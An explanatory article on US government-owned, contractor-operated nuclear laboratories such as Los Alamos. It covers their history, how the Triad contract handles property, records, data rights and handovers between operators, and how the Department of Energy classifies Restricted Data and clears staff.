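# Government-owned, contractor-operated national laboratories: state control under changing operators

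## What is a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory?

In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, or GOCO, the state owns the site, buildings and equipment, while an outside organization, called the operator, employs the staff and manages the work under a contract. The operator may be a university, a company or a consortium. The United States built its first atomic bombs this way. It still relies on the arrangement to design nuclear weapons, at Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, and to design the reactors that power its submarines and aircraft carriers. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, sixteen of the seventeen laboratories that the Department of Energy (DOE) owns are GOCOs.

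### Los Alamos in 1943

By October 1942 the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build an atomic bomb, needed a place where scientists could develop, assemble and test the weapon. Army engineers looked at five sites in New Mexico. Isolation was their first requirement, according to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973). They also wanted room for a testing ground, winters that allowed outdoor work, few people within a hundred miles and a long distance from any coast. The Los Alamos Ranch School met these requirements. It stood on a mesa with an easily guarded entrance, and its buildings could house the first arrivals. The government already owned some 46,667 of the 54,000 acres the army thought it would need, and most of the rest was cheap grazing land. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, chose the site after his staff discussed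 it with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's director. A lieutenant colonel became commanding officer of the post.

The University of California became the "Operating Contractor to administer the technical work". The laboratory history *Los Alamos: Beginning of an Era* dates the university's selection to 1 January 1943, and a formal nonprofit contract with the army's Manhattan Engineer District followed soon after. Building had already begun by then. The first plan had assumed 30 scientists, but by December the army was ordering temporary quarters for about 300 people. Construction crews brought the population to 1,500 before the last pupils had left the school.

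The army owned and paid for Los Alamos, while the University of California employed the staff and supplied the managers. A civilian physicist there worked for the university, but in an army building, with government equipment, on a problem the army had set. This division of roles continued after the war and after the army's involvement ended. Thirty years later, the title page of the *Manhattan District History* still listed both the "scientific laboratory of the University of California" and the United States Atomic Energy Commission, with the contract number underneath.

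### Why the government chose this form

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency and the predecessor of DOE, in 1946 to take over the army's nuclear work. Dale and Moy (2000), in *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, point out that the commission had clear legal authority to turn its laboratories into ordinary government establishments with civil-service staff. It chose to keep the wartime contracts, and a principal reason was that most of the scientists did not want to become civil servants or soldiers. They preferred universities and industry, where they had more freedom and better pay.

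The form met that preference because an operator's employees do not work for the government. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring therefore do not apply to them, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). Dale and Moy quote the House Appropriations Committee, which complained in the early 1960s that contracts with nonprofit bodies were often "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". Avoiding those scales was indeed much of the purpose. In a 1962 review, President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, recommended changing civil-service pay so that the government could attract outstanding technical people, while keeping outside bodies at work on complex technical programmes.

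Apart from pay, the commission used contractors because some of the skill it wanted lay in whole organisations and could not be hired one person at a time. When it needed an operator for Sandia, the Albuquerque laboratory that took over the engineering of nuclear weapons from Los Alamos, it persuaded the telephone company AT&T to take the job. The commissioners wanted both the research strength of AT&T's Bell Laboratories and the factory experience of Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. Sandia National Laboratories also argues that working for a contractor insulates scientists from political pressure and leaves them free to give impartial advice. That may be true, but the laboratory is describing its own merits, and the pay and hiring rules explain the choice well enough without this argument.

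The University of Chicago came to think that running nuclear production plants in peacetime did not fit its educational mission and asked to be relieved of the work. Monsanto, a chemical company, took over the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. This was an early handover, the transfer of a laboratory from one operator to the next. The University of California had fewer reservations and stayed at Los Alamos.

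### Neither civil service nor supplier

The government runs many American defence laboratories itself, with its own employees in its own buildings. Howieson, Clavin and Sedenberg (2013), in *Federal Security Laboratory Governance Panels*, counted about 80 major federal laboratories concerned with national security, over half of them government-operated. The oldest of those belonging to the armed services is the Naval Research Laboratory, founded in 1923. Its researchers are federal employees, and its managers must follow federal hiring practice, apart from some experimental exemptions. Staff at contractor-run centres have more freedom. Depending on their contracts, some can claim copyright, consult for industry or take part in start-ups based on the laboratory's technology.

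Howieson and colleagues brought together current and former laboratory directors and officials, who did not think that the freer form of governance produces better laboratories. They knew of exemplary and substandard laboratories under every form, and they advised against moving all the laboratories to a single one. The panellists were giving their opinions and no one measured performance, but they had run such laboratories.

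A private company that sells to the state differs from a GOCO operator because it works in its own plant, has other customers, and can carry what it learns from one job to the next. A GOCO operator works in the government's plant and sees the government's secrets, which creates a conflict of interest if the same company also wants to sell to the government. Dale and Moy describe the Space Technologies Laboratory, which the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge ran for the Air Force to coordinate work on long-range missiles. The firm had promised not to bid for missile hardware. After a merger in 1958 turned it into TRW, the new company proposed to compete for defence production while continuing to run the laboratory. Its rivals objected. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, argued that coordinating a missile programme was inherently government work and that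 the Air Force should do it with its own staff. A House committee rejected that argument, and in 1960 a new nonprofit body, the Aerospace Corporation, took over the laboratory's duties.

The nuclear laboratories avoided this quarrel in their early years because the Atomic Energy Act prohibited a commercial nuclear weapons industry, so operators had no market in which to exploit their position. AT&T, for example, could run Sandia without being suspected of planning to sell nuclear weapons itself. Richard Tybout, a 1950s observer quoted by Dale and Moy, called the result "an amalgam of capitalism and socialism".

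### Contracts, centres and agencies

Two legal terms recur in the history of these laboratories, and official writing often runs them together.

A management and operating contract is the special type of federal contract under which an operator runs a government-owned laboratory or plant. The definition in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6*, part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, covers any "Government-owned or -controlled research, development, special production, or testing establishment" that serves mainly one or more major programmes of the agency concerned. Several features mark such a contract out from ordinary purchasing:

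- The work needs government facilities, for instance because private enterprise cannot or will not use its own.
- The agency has to stay close to the operator on matters such as safety, security and cost.
- The operator keeps the work wholly or largely apart from its other business.
- The work is long-term, so people and projects need protection if the operator changes.

An operator may guard the plant, but no such contract can let it make basic government policy or take charge of government personnel.

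A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research body that the government pays for and an outside organisation runs, in a long-term relationship with a sponsoring agency. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's purchasing rules, requires an FFRDC to meet a long-term research need that neither the government nor its existing contractors can meet as effectively. An FFRDC gets special access to government data, staff and facilities. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms. Agreements last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew them after a review. In 2021 there were 42 FFRDCs, 16 of them under DOE.

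Los Alamos and Livermore are both GOCOs and federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), but the two categories do not fully overlap. The Congressional Research Service describes FFRDCs as a kind of GOCO, which is too simple as a general rule. RAND, the research organisation that advised the Air Force after the war, became an independent private corporation in 1948 and was the model for many later centres. The rules also leave it to each sponsoring agreement to make clear who owns the capital assets if the relationship ends. The naval reactor laboratories, which work under a management and operating contract, are GOCOs but not FFRDCs.

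DOE owns the laboratories, and since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, has overseen the nuclear weapons work. Congress created the NNSA after allegations in 1999 that poor security at Los Alamos and other laboratories had let weapons designs reach China. This changed which officials the laboratories answered to but not the contractor system.

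### Who runs the laboratories now

The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, dated 7 July 2026, lists the current operators of the main nuclear laboratories. It gives 30 September 2026 as the end date of the Livermore contract, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) signed an extension to 30 September 2031, without competition, on 21 November 2024. The University of California, one of the companies' partners at Livermore, announced the extension, and the table in NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* gives the later date. The version of the list below uses that date.

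| Laboratory | Operator | Parent bodies | Last competed (fiscal year) | Contract ends | FFRDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security, LLC | Battelle Memorial Institute, University of California, Texas A&M University | 2018 | 31 October 2028 | Yes |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | Bechtel National, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | 2007 | 30 September 2031, with an option to 30 September 2032 | Yes |
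| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC | Honeywell International | 2016 | 30 April 2027 | Yes |
| Naval Nuclear Laboratory (formerly Bettis and Knolls) | Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC | Fluor Corporation | 2018 | 30 September 2028 | No |

Each parent body holds its contract through a separate company. Triad, for example, is a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold a single laboratory contract. All four contracts are cost-plus, meaning the government reimburses the cost of running the laboratory and pays the operator a fee on top. At Livermore the fee depends on the government's assessment of the operator's performance. The fee at the naval laboratory is fixed, while Los Alamos and Sandia combine a fixed fee with a performance-based one.

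The time between competitions varies widely. Livermore will have gone 24 years on a single competition when its extension ends. Stanford University has run another DOE laboratory, the SLAC accelerator laboratory, since 1962, and the list shows no competition for that contract. Sandia's operator has changed hands and then been replaced. Sandia Corporation, its first operating company, began in 1949 under Western Electric and belonged to Lockheed Martin from 1993, until a Honeywell subsidiary took over the laboratory in 2017. A recompetition, in which the government puts the contract out to open bidding instead of extending it, is expensive for both the government and the bidders. Six of NNSA's eight contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. The agency decided to hold one competition every other year instead, partly because its senior staff could not run so many at once.

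### Three measures of control

A common view is that the state keeps control of these laboratories even as the universities and companies that operate them change. Testing that claim requires defining control, and it helps to separate three aspects of it.

Ownership concerns who holds title to the site, the equipment and the results of the work. Direction concerns who sets and supervises the work. Secrecy concerns who decides what the staff may publish, which for nuclear weapons depends largely on a legal category of information called Restricted Data. At wartime Los Alamos the army held all three. It owned the mesa, set the task, and kept the work so secret that people did much of their business by word of mouth and destroyed some of the records.

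The three need not go together. In RAND's first years as a private corporation, the Air Force was its only patron and so had great influence over its work without owning it. A department can also own a laboratory and know little about what goes on inside it.

The claim that the state keeps control would fail if a laboratory passed to an operator along with its contract, or if an operator could set its own programme against the agency's wishes or decide for itself which weapons research to publish. A weaker failure would be harder to spot, because the state could keep every formal power and still depend on an operator it could not do without. The Federal Acquisition Regulation addresses this risk by requiring officials to secure "broad and continuing rights" for the government to step into an operator's technical and managerial decisions. The stated reason is that the work is so unusual, and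 depends so heavily on expert staff who stay in place, that the government often has limited ability to hold a competition or bring in a new operator.

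## What stays with the government when the operator changes?

What the government keeps when an operator leaves depends mostly on the terms the operator agreed to at the start. For Los Alamos, those terms are public in NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, the contract (No. 89233218CNA000001) that the agency awarded to Triad National Security in June 2018. NNSA posts a conformed copy, which incorporates later amendments into the original text. The agency's web page for these documents, *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, marks conformed copies as unofficial, and the signed contract and separate amendments remain the official version.

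Most of the clauses specific to Los Alamos are in sections G and H, while section I largely repeats standard clauses from the federal purchasing rules. A 2024 amendment deleted one clause from section I, which lowered the number of each later clause by one. The clauses on property, termination, records and data rights are now I-10, I-12, I-19 and I-21, but older NNSA copies list them as I-11, I-13, I-20 and I-22. Many of the powers in the contract belong to the contracting officer, the only federal official who can change its terms or waive its requirements.

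### A company with a single purpose

Clause H-31 requires Triad to exist solely to run Los Alamos and to keep its own policies and procedures. This makes the operator easier to remove. If Battelle ran Los Alamos as one of its own departments, the laboratory's payroll, purchasing and insurance would soon mix with those of Battelle's other work, and someone would have to separate them before a new operator could start. Triad's subcontracts, debts and files concern only Los Alamos, so a successor can take them over largely unchanged.

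The weakness of hiring a company like Triad, which has no other business, is that it has little money of its own, so the government might collect very little on a large claim against it. Triad spends government money, and the government keeps title to whatever Triad has not yet spent, even money in the account from which Triad pays its bills. Triad's own income is its fee, which could reach $40.8 million in the first year on work that NNSA expected to cost about $1.8 billion. Triad earned $33.1 million that year.

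Under G-4, Triad's parents, Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M, guarantee the contract. They accept joint and several liability, so the government could pursue any one of them for the full amount owed. Under G-5, both sides agree that the government awarded the contract on the basis of these three organizations, and Triad may not replace any of them without the contracting officer's prior written approval.

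Replacing a special-purpose company can leave some of the institutions behind it in place. According to Exchange Monitor, the University of California was the main partner in Los Alamos National Security, the company that Triad replaced; the other partners were Bechtel National, AECOM and BWX Technologies. The university, which had run the laboratory alone for most of its history, then returned as a member of Triad. NNSA could therefore replace the company and keep the university. Using special-purpose companies makes the operating company replaceable, but it is less clear whether the institutions behind it are equally replaceable.

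### Who gives the orders

Under H-17, Triad hires and trains everyone at the laboratory, and these people "shall not be deemed employees of the NNSA or the Government". NNSA therefore has to work through Triad and cannot manage them as a department manages its own officials.

The government has considerable control over the lab through the contractor. Under clause H-12, NNSA alone decides how closely to supervise Triad, which must give the agency's overseers complete access to facilities, information and personnel. Under H-11, Triad is responsible for the quality of its work whether or not NNSA has evaluated it. The contracting officer can also cut Triad's fee if it breaks the safety or security rules. However, the right of access doesn't ensure that NNSA has enough capable people to use it.

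In an ordinary contract, both sides must agree to a change. Under H-13, the contracting officer can add, rewrite or delete clauses at any time without the contractor's agreement, provided that law, regulation or policy has changed. This power covers all of section H, including H-12 and H-13, as well as the clauses drawn from the purchasing rules. The condition is a fairly loose limit, because the government also makes the laws, regulations and policies.

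I-18 sets a gentler procedure for revising the list of DOE directives that Triad must follow. The contracting officer must notify Triad of a revision, Triad has 30 days to explain how it would affect cost, schedule and technical work, and then the contracting officer decides. Triad has agreed in advance that unilateral changes do not entitle it to a larger fee. The contract had reached amendment number 237 by the end of January 2026, though about 150 of the amendments adjusted the funding.

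Under H-15, NNSA may also give any part of the work to another contractor or to federal employees, and Triad must let them onto the site and cooperate with them. This is useful when the government is unhappy with one programme but does not want to replace the operator.

If Triad will not remove an employee whom DOE considers incompetent, careless or insubordinate, the contracting officer may order the removal under clause I-17, with the approval of NNSA's administrator or the Secretary of Energy. This power extends to the laboratory's most senior person for serious failures of performance. However, the government does not intend the clause to affect the scientific integrity of people who must give the President or Congress an independent judgement on whether the nuclear weapons are safe and reliable.

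NNSA also decides how long Triad stays. The contract ran for five years, with five one-year options that NNSA could exercise without Triad's consent. GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* (2022) reports that NNSA exercised all five in late 2022. GovConWire put the contract's potential value at $25 billion over ten years, but by the end of January 2026, with almost three years left, NNSA had committed $32.1 billion to it.

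### What the government owns

Clause I-10 and DOE property clause I-27 determine who owns physical property. When Triad buys a microscope and charges it to the contract, title passes directly from the vendor to the government on delivery. If Triad supplies something of its own at the government's expense, title passes when the item goes into use, when processing of it begins or when the government pays for it, whichever comes first. Attaching a government machine to something Triad owns does not change who owns the machine. Triad may use government property only for the contract, unless the contracting officer approves another use.

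The government also carries an owner's risks. Triad generally does not have to pay for lost or damaged property unless its managers acted in bad faith, ignored written instructions to protect it or failed to maintain an approved system for tracking it.

The definition of property in I-10 leaves out software and intellectual property, which other clauses cover. These probably matter more to a weapons laboratory than equipment such as microscopes.

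Under I-19, the government owns the records that Triad acquires or generates while doing the work. Triad owns some categories, mainly personnel files, legal files, most purchasing files, papers on patents and licences, and confidential records of the company's finances and governance. The government may still inspect and copy these records, and when the contract ends it may ask for the originals or copies, for itself or for the next operator.

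Under I-21, rights in data and software depend largely on where the material came from and who paid for it. The government owns all technical data and software that Triad first produces under the contract, unless NNSA's patent lawyers agree otherwise in writing. It can call for delivery at any time, and Triad must leave a copy at the laboratory. The government also gets "unlimited rights" in most other technical data and software that Triad specifically uses in the work, which means it can use, alter and publish them for any purpose.

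Software developed at private expense gets more protection if it is a trade secret, confidential commercial material or a published copyrighted program. The government does not acquire title to it, but receives an irrevocable, paid-up licence for any such Triad software used in the work. If Triad has marked the software properly, the government may run it on the computer it was acquired for, keep a backup and take it along if the computer moves to another government site. It may also let certain service contractors use the program under the same restrictions. These limits would matter a great deal for the weights of an AI model that a company had trained before bringing it to such a laboratory.

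Triad, rather than the government, can also hold title to some inventions made at the laboratory, and it can ask permission to claim copyright in unclassified software if that would help bring the software to market. But it holds these rights largely for the laboratory's benefit. After licensing costs and the inventors' share, royalties pay for research, technology transfer and education at Los Alamos. When the contract ends, I-22 requires Triad to transfer the portfolio, including any shares it has acquired in outside companies, "as one package" to the next operator or the government. The contract allows an exception for inventions that Triad patents and licenses entirely with private money.

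### Ending one contract and starting the next

Under the termination clause, I-12, the government can end all or part of the contract early for convenience or for default. Termination for convenience requires only a decision that ending the work is in the government's interest. Termination for default applies if Triad fails to perform and does not correct the failure within 10 days of a notice, or longer if the contracting officer allows. In both cases Triad must stop the terminated work and, as the contracting officer directs, sign over its rights under the related subcontracts. It must also deliver unfinished work, plans, drawings and special tools. Triad then has up to a year to submit a settlement proposal. If the termination was for convenience, it keeps a share of the fee proportional to the work completed.

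A laboratory that works with plutonium cannot be shut down first and have its paperwork settled later, so the clauses that keep it running are more important than the power to stop it.

The main clause is H-1 of Triad's contract. When Triad took over, it assumed its predecessor's existing obligations, including subcontracts, research agreements with universities, property leases, environmental permits, emergency agreements and lawsuits. It also agreed to transfer its own obligations to a successor if the contracting officer tells it to. Otherwise, it must close them out itself. The government therefore decides which agreements pass to the next operator, and Triad cannot on its own keep one that its successor needs or hand over a burdensome one.

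Under H-8, the laboratory's management systems stay in place after a change of operator until the new operator has dealt with the relevant requirements of its contract. If a change to a system needs NNSA's approval, the old system stays until the contracting officer approves the change. The new operator can therefore use existing procedures, such as those for approving experiments, from its first day. Bad procedures also carry over, and NNSA seems to have recognised this problem, since H-20 separately requires Triad to improve the laboratory's organisational culture.

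### A handover, item by item

Triad's contract ends on 31 October 2028. If a different company won a recompetition and took over on 1 November, on terms like those Triad accepted in 2018, it would begin preparing about four months earlier. In 2018 NNSA paid Triad a fixed $12.4 million for this transition period and wanted a transition plan within the first ten days. Triad became responsible for the laboratory only when that period ended, on 1 November 2018.

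The government still owns a laboratory building after the operator changes at the end of 31 October. Triad and the new operator must reconcile the property inventory together, so that the new operator's account of the equipment begins where Triad's ends. The new operator must also look for and report any existing contamination in the building. If Congress has provided the money, DOE reimburses the new operator for civil liabilities arising from conditions before the takeover, but the new operator is responsible under its own contract for anything it makes worse. If Triad rents the building, the lease transfers with the other obligations under H-1.

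A computer code that Triad's scientists wrote to simulate an explosion does not need a change of owner either, because the government owned it from the beginning. Triad has to leave a copy at the laboratory. If Triad had permission to claim copyright in an unclassified version and had licensed that version to an engineering firm, the copyright, the licence and the royalty account would go to the new operator or the government in the package that I-22 requires. If the code relies on a program that one of Triad's parent organizations developed at private expense, the restrictions on that program survive the handover, and the lawyers would need to check that the new operator may use it.

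A subcontract does have to be transferred, because Triad signed it in its own name and the supplier has no contract with the government. During the transition, the contracting officer directs Triad to assign the subcontract to the new company. From 1 November, the supplier delivers the same goods to the same place but invoices the new company.

A lawsuit can also pass to the new operator, though Triad may still owe some of the costs. If a supplier sued Triad in 2027 over unpaid work, the contracting officer could direct Triad to transfer the case to the new operator, which would take it over with the other obligations it inherits. DOE reimburses the new operator for civil liability arising from what Triad did before the handover. But Triad remains liable for any costs in the case that the contract does not allow it to charge to the government, even after the transfer. By then Triad may have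 no business left, so its parents' guarantee could become important.

The physicist is the difficult case, because nobody can transfer a person to a new employer by assigning a contract. H-1 lists leases, permits and lawsuits among the obligations that move, but not the employment of staff. On 31 October the physicist works for Triad, which is about to lose its only business. To keep working at the laboratory on 1 November, the physicist has to take a job with the new company. The government can make this easier. DOE grants security clearances itself, and the new operator may skip the usual background review for an applicant who already has one. The government also pays for staff on terms set out in separate personnel appendices, whichever company employs them.

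The physicist's research notes and security file belong to the government and stay where they are. Most people in this position would probably stay too, since few other employers need someone who has spent a career on classified weapons work. But that would be their choice, and H-17 gives the government no authority over them as an employer. Owning the laboratory gives the state nearly complete control over its contents but no control over its staff, whose expertise is a large part of the laboratory's value.

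### What leaves with the operator

The most important loss is probably the senior managers whom the operator's parent organizations supplied. The contract gives a Battelle e-mail address for Triad's president, Thomas Mason, who is also the laboratory director. NNSA included a penalty to help keep such managers in place at the start. If Triad moves or replaces a key manager without approval within three years of the manager's arrival, it forfeits three years of the pay and bonuses that the government would otherwise reimburse for the post. The penalty applies only to the company, and only while it has the contract, so it does not keep managers at Los Alamos afterwards.

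The operator's parent organizations and their partners also help from outside the laboratory. Texas A&M University System's *NNSA Awards Los Alamos National Laboratory Management & Operating Contract* names Fluor Federal Services and a Huntington Ingalls business among the firms supporting Triad. H-20 required Triad to draw on Fluor in its first six months to re-examine at-risk construction projects. A new operator would bring its own partners and might need time to learn what the old ones knew.

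Parent-company systems can also leave with the operator. Triad may adopt a parent's system for payroll or purchasing, for example, if that is more efficient, but H-29 then requires it to make sure that the data can move readily to a successor. The new operator could therefore start with complete payroll records but a different payroll program.

The operator can legitimately take some knowledge with it. Once Triad has delivered the data its contract requires, it may use data it first produced under the contract for private purposes, subject to patent and security rules and to exceptions such as uranium enrichment technology. But it must return classified documents to DOE unless it gets permission to keep them.

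Internal board records belong to the operator under I-19. H-13 defines them narrowly, as records directly related to the operations of Triad's board and its parent entity, so Triad could not protect an ordinary technical report by sending it to the board. The government can still inspect the board's papers and ask for copies. But its right of inspection covers records in Triad's possession, and seems not to cover papers that a parent keeps only at its own headquarters, such as those about whether the contract is worth having.

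## Who decides what is secret at these laboratories?

Under the Atomic Energy Act, DOE decides what is secret about nuclear weapons, and the Act binds people whether or not they have signed a government contract. An operator can take away some of what it has learned at a laboratory, but it cannot decide whether that knowledge is secret. Of the three measures of control, secrecy therefore depends least on who the operator is. If another company replaced Triad at Los Alamos, its staff would apply the same rules to the same documents, and the same DOE office would decide doubtful cases.

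### What counts as Restricted Data

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress defined restricted data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, or on using that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". An early draft from Senator McMahon would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, Congress found the two too hard to separate and controlled the whole subject instead.

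Congress replaced the Act in 1954 with a version that, as amended, is still the law. The new Act added the design of weapons to the definition and changed "fissionable material" to "special nuclear material", but the category stayed about as wide. The larger change was that the commission could now publish data if doing so posed no "undue risk", a test that left more room for judgement. Congress wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations, which they could not do without the information.

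### Secret from the moment it exists

On the usual reading of the Act, Restricted Data is "born secret", or "born classified". If someone works out a new way to design a bomb, the result is secret at once, even if no official has seen it and the government neither paid for the work nor owns the result. Quist points out the odd consequence that a person without a security clearance could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act does not forbid producing such data, but forbids passing it to people without authorization.

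DOE applies the Act through Part 1045 of its regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), whose wording is a little softer than the Act's. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the director of DOE's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination", and the director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Quist objected to the same test in an earlier version of the regulation. He argued that if the Act has already made the information secret, the director has nothing left to classify and can only decide whether the information fits the definition. He doubted that the Act allows the extra discretion. The dispute hardly matters to an operator, because DOE makes the decision on either view.

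Part 1045 sets stricter rules for classifying information that private people produce without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and DOE must then publish a notice of the decision. The first such decision came on 26 June 2001 and covered parts of SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers. Work at Los Alamos does not go through this procedure because Triad does that work under a government contract.

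### The *Progressive* case

The born-secret reading is hard to reconcile with the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance. For decades nobody challenged the reading in court. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges when the commission asked them to.

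In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent DOE an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check its accuracy. DOE replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused and said it would publish the article unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

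In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the defendants argued that everything in the magazine's article was already public, but Judge Warren found concepts in it that he could not find in the public literature. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but thought it might help "a medium size nation to move faster". He weighed the damage to press freedom if he wrongly ruled against the magazine against the possibility that wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. After his proposal for mediation failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, which was to his knowledge the first of its kind against a publication.

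The ruling gives only limited support to the born-secret reading. Warren's finding that the Act was neither vague nor too broad covered only its application to this article, and he relied heavily on the harm that publication would do. He also concluded that he could have granted the injunction without the Act. He therefore did not have to decide whether the government can suppress information merely because it fits the definition of Restricted Data. A preliminary injunction also requires only a reasonable likelihood that the government will win, and it lasts only until a final decision.

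That decision never came, because the government dropped the case in September 1979 after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The magazine's editor told The Harvard Crimson that the case had cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees so far. When Quist wrote his history, this was still the only lawsuit the government had brought over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

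A final ruling against the government would have mattered most to journalists and independent researchers, but it would probably have changed little at the laboratories. Laboratory staff work on the government's own information and must accept the security rules to get access to it. A court could protect *The Progressive* and still let DOE stop a Triad employee from publishing a weapon design.

### One report's path through the system

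Suppose a physicist at Los Alamos writes a report on how a plutonium alloy behaves at the pressures inside a nuclear explosion. Part 1045 lists subjects that DOE generally presumes to be secret and others it presumes to be open. The open list includes the properties of most plutonium alloys at ordinary temperature and pressure, but their properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are on the secret list if they are useful mainly for weapons work. The physicist therefore has to treat the draft as secret from the start, marking it as a working paper and protecting it at the highest level it might need.

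A Restricted Data derivative classifier must review the report before it leaves the group that wrote it, or once it is 180 days old. At a contractor-run laboratory, the classifier will often be one of the operator's own employees. Those employees need a written designation, by name or position. All classifiers must retrain every two years and may judge documents only in subjects they know.

The classifier works from a classification guide, which contains written instructions on which facts about a weapon, project or programme are secret, and at what level. DOE issues these guides itself or jointly with other agencies. If another agency writes one that covers Restricted Data, DOE has to review it. The classifier finds the entry for the alloy, marks the report accordingly and puts their name and the guide's title on the front page. The classifier can also base the decision on an older document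 in which each section is already marked.

If the guide does not cover the alloy, the classifier may not decide whether the report is classified. The report goes to a federal official who manages Restricted Data for the agency and, if that official knows of no other guidance, to the director of the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance already covers the subject. If it does not, the director must make an initial determination and report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. Until then, everyone treats the report as at least Secret, the middle of the three classification levels.

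In deciding, the director weighs the help that publication would give to foreign weapons programmes or terrorists against its benefits to public discussion and the economy. The director also considers whether the fact is so widely known that classifying it would discredit the system. The regulation forbids DOE to classify information to hide a violation of the law, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. The last two prohibitions would matter to an operator that wanted to hide its mistakes or methods from rivals bidding for the next contract.

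Any document that might contain Restricted Data must go to the director, or to a DOE official with delegated authority, before public release. This applies to the physicist's report even if the classifier thinks it contains nothing secret. The classifier can cut the secret passages from a properly marked report to make a version for colleagues, but not to make one for a journal.

Declassification involves two decisions. The first is whether a fact still needs to be secret, which DOE's director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides for Restricted Data. The second is whether a particular document still contains secret facts, which people with authority from DOE decide using the guides. DOE can delegate this second decision to contractors' employees, who may declassify a document only by applying decisions DOE has already made about its contents. Neither time alone nor a leak declassifies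 Restricted Data, and staff who see a leaked secret in a newspaper may not confirm that it is accurate.

The Energy and Defense Departments jointly decide whether to publish information that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. If they cannot agree, the President decides under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

The physicist can challenge a classification, and the regulation forbids retaliation for doing so. The appeal goes to the director of the Office of Classification and then to the director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, both DOE officials. This keeps operators from loosening secrecy, but it also means nobody outside the department routinely checks whether it keeps too much secret.

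The government has less control in practice than on paper. Derivative classifiers make the routine decisions, and a federal official may never see a report that stays inside the laboratory. Part 1045 requires each agency to check only a sample of these decisions. DOE writes the rules, but it depends on the operator's staff to recognise which rule applies to a new piece of physics.

### How ordinary secrets differ

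Most American government secrets fall under a different system, which President Obama set out in Executive Order 13526. Under the order, information becomes secret only when an authorized official classifies it. The official must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the information must belong to one of the order's listed categories. The government must also own the information, control it or have had it produced.

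This last condition makes little difference for work inside a GOCO laboratory, because the operator produces its results for the government, but it matters for work done elsewhere. If a retired weapons designer worked out a new bomb design at home, using nothing from the laboratory, the Atomic Energy Act would cover the design, but the executive order probably would not.

The systems also differ in how secrecy ends. Ordinary secrets can become public automatically on a set date, and people who want a document released can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but that panel has no power over Restricted Data. A President can replace the executive order that governs ordinary secrets, whereas changing the definition of Restricted Data takes an act of Congress.

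### Clearing people and companies

The government also decides who may see the secrets. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could make or continue its research and production contracts only if the contractor agreed in writing to keep people away from restricted data until the FBI had investigated them and the commission had approved them. The clearance for full access is called a Q clearance. After 1954 the commission added a more limited L clearance for Confidential information, which made it easier to share information with industry.

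The security clause in Triad's contract with NNSA, I-15, sets out these controls. If an applicant has no clearance, Triad first verifies their degrees, contacts their employers of the past three years, checks credit and police records where the law allows, and tests for illegal drugs. DOE then decides whether to grant the clearance. Triad can hire the applicant before that decision, but cannot let them see anything classified until DOE grants the clearance.

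The company itself must pass a similar test. Before it won the contract, Triad had to disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence on a federal form, and it must report changes immediately. DOE decides whether a change creates an undue risk, after considering any remedy Triad proposes, and the contracting officer can give written instructions to protect classified information in the meantime. The government can end the contract for convenience if Triad cannot or will not fix the problem, or for default if Triad brought in a foreign owner to escape its obligations. Subcontractors whose staff need clearances must pass the same check before they get any work.

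### What happens when an operator fails

People who disclose secrets without authorization, or fail to protect them, can face prosecution. The security clause applies this warning to Triad and its employees, agents and subcontractors. In 1946 Congress allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended it. Under Part 1045, anyone whose negligence causes information to be wrongly classified can also face sanctions, from a reprimand to criminal penalties.

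Cutting a contractor's fee is a more practical penalty for careless security than prosecution, which is better suited to spies. Clause I-20 of Triad's contract sorts security failures into three degrees, with larger fee cuts for more serious failures. Triad and its parent organizations bear the cut, which does not reduce the research budget.

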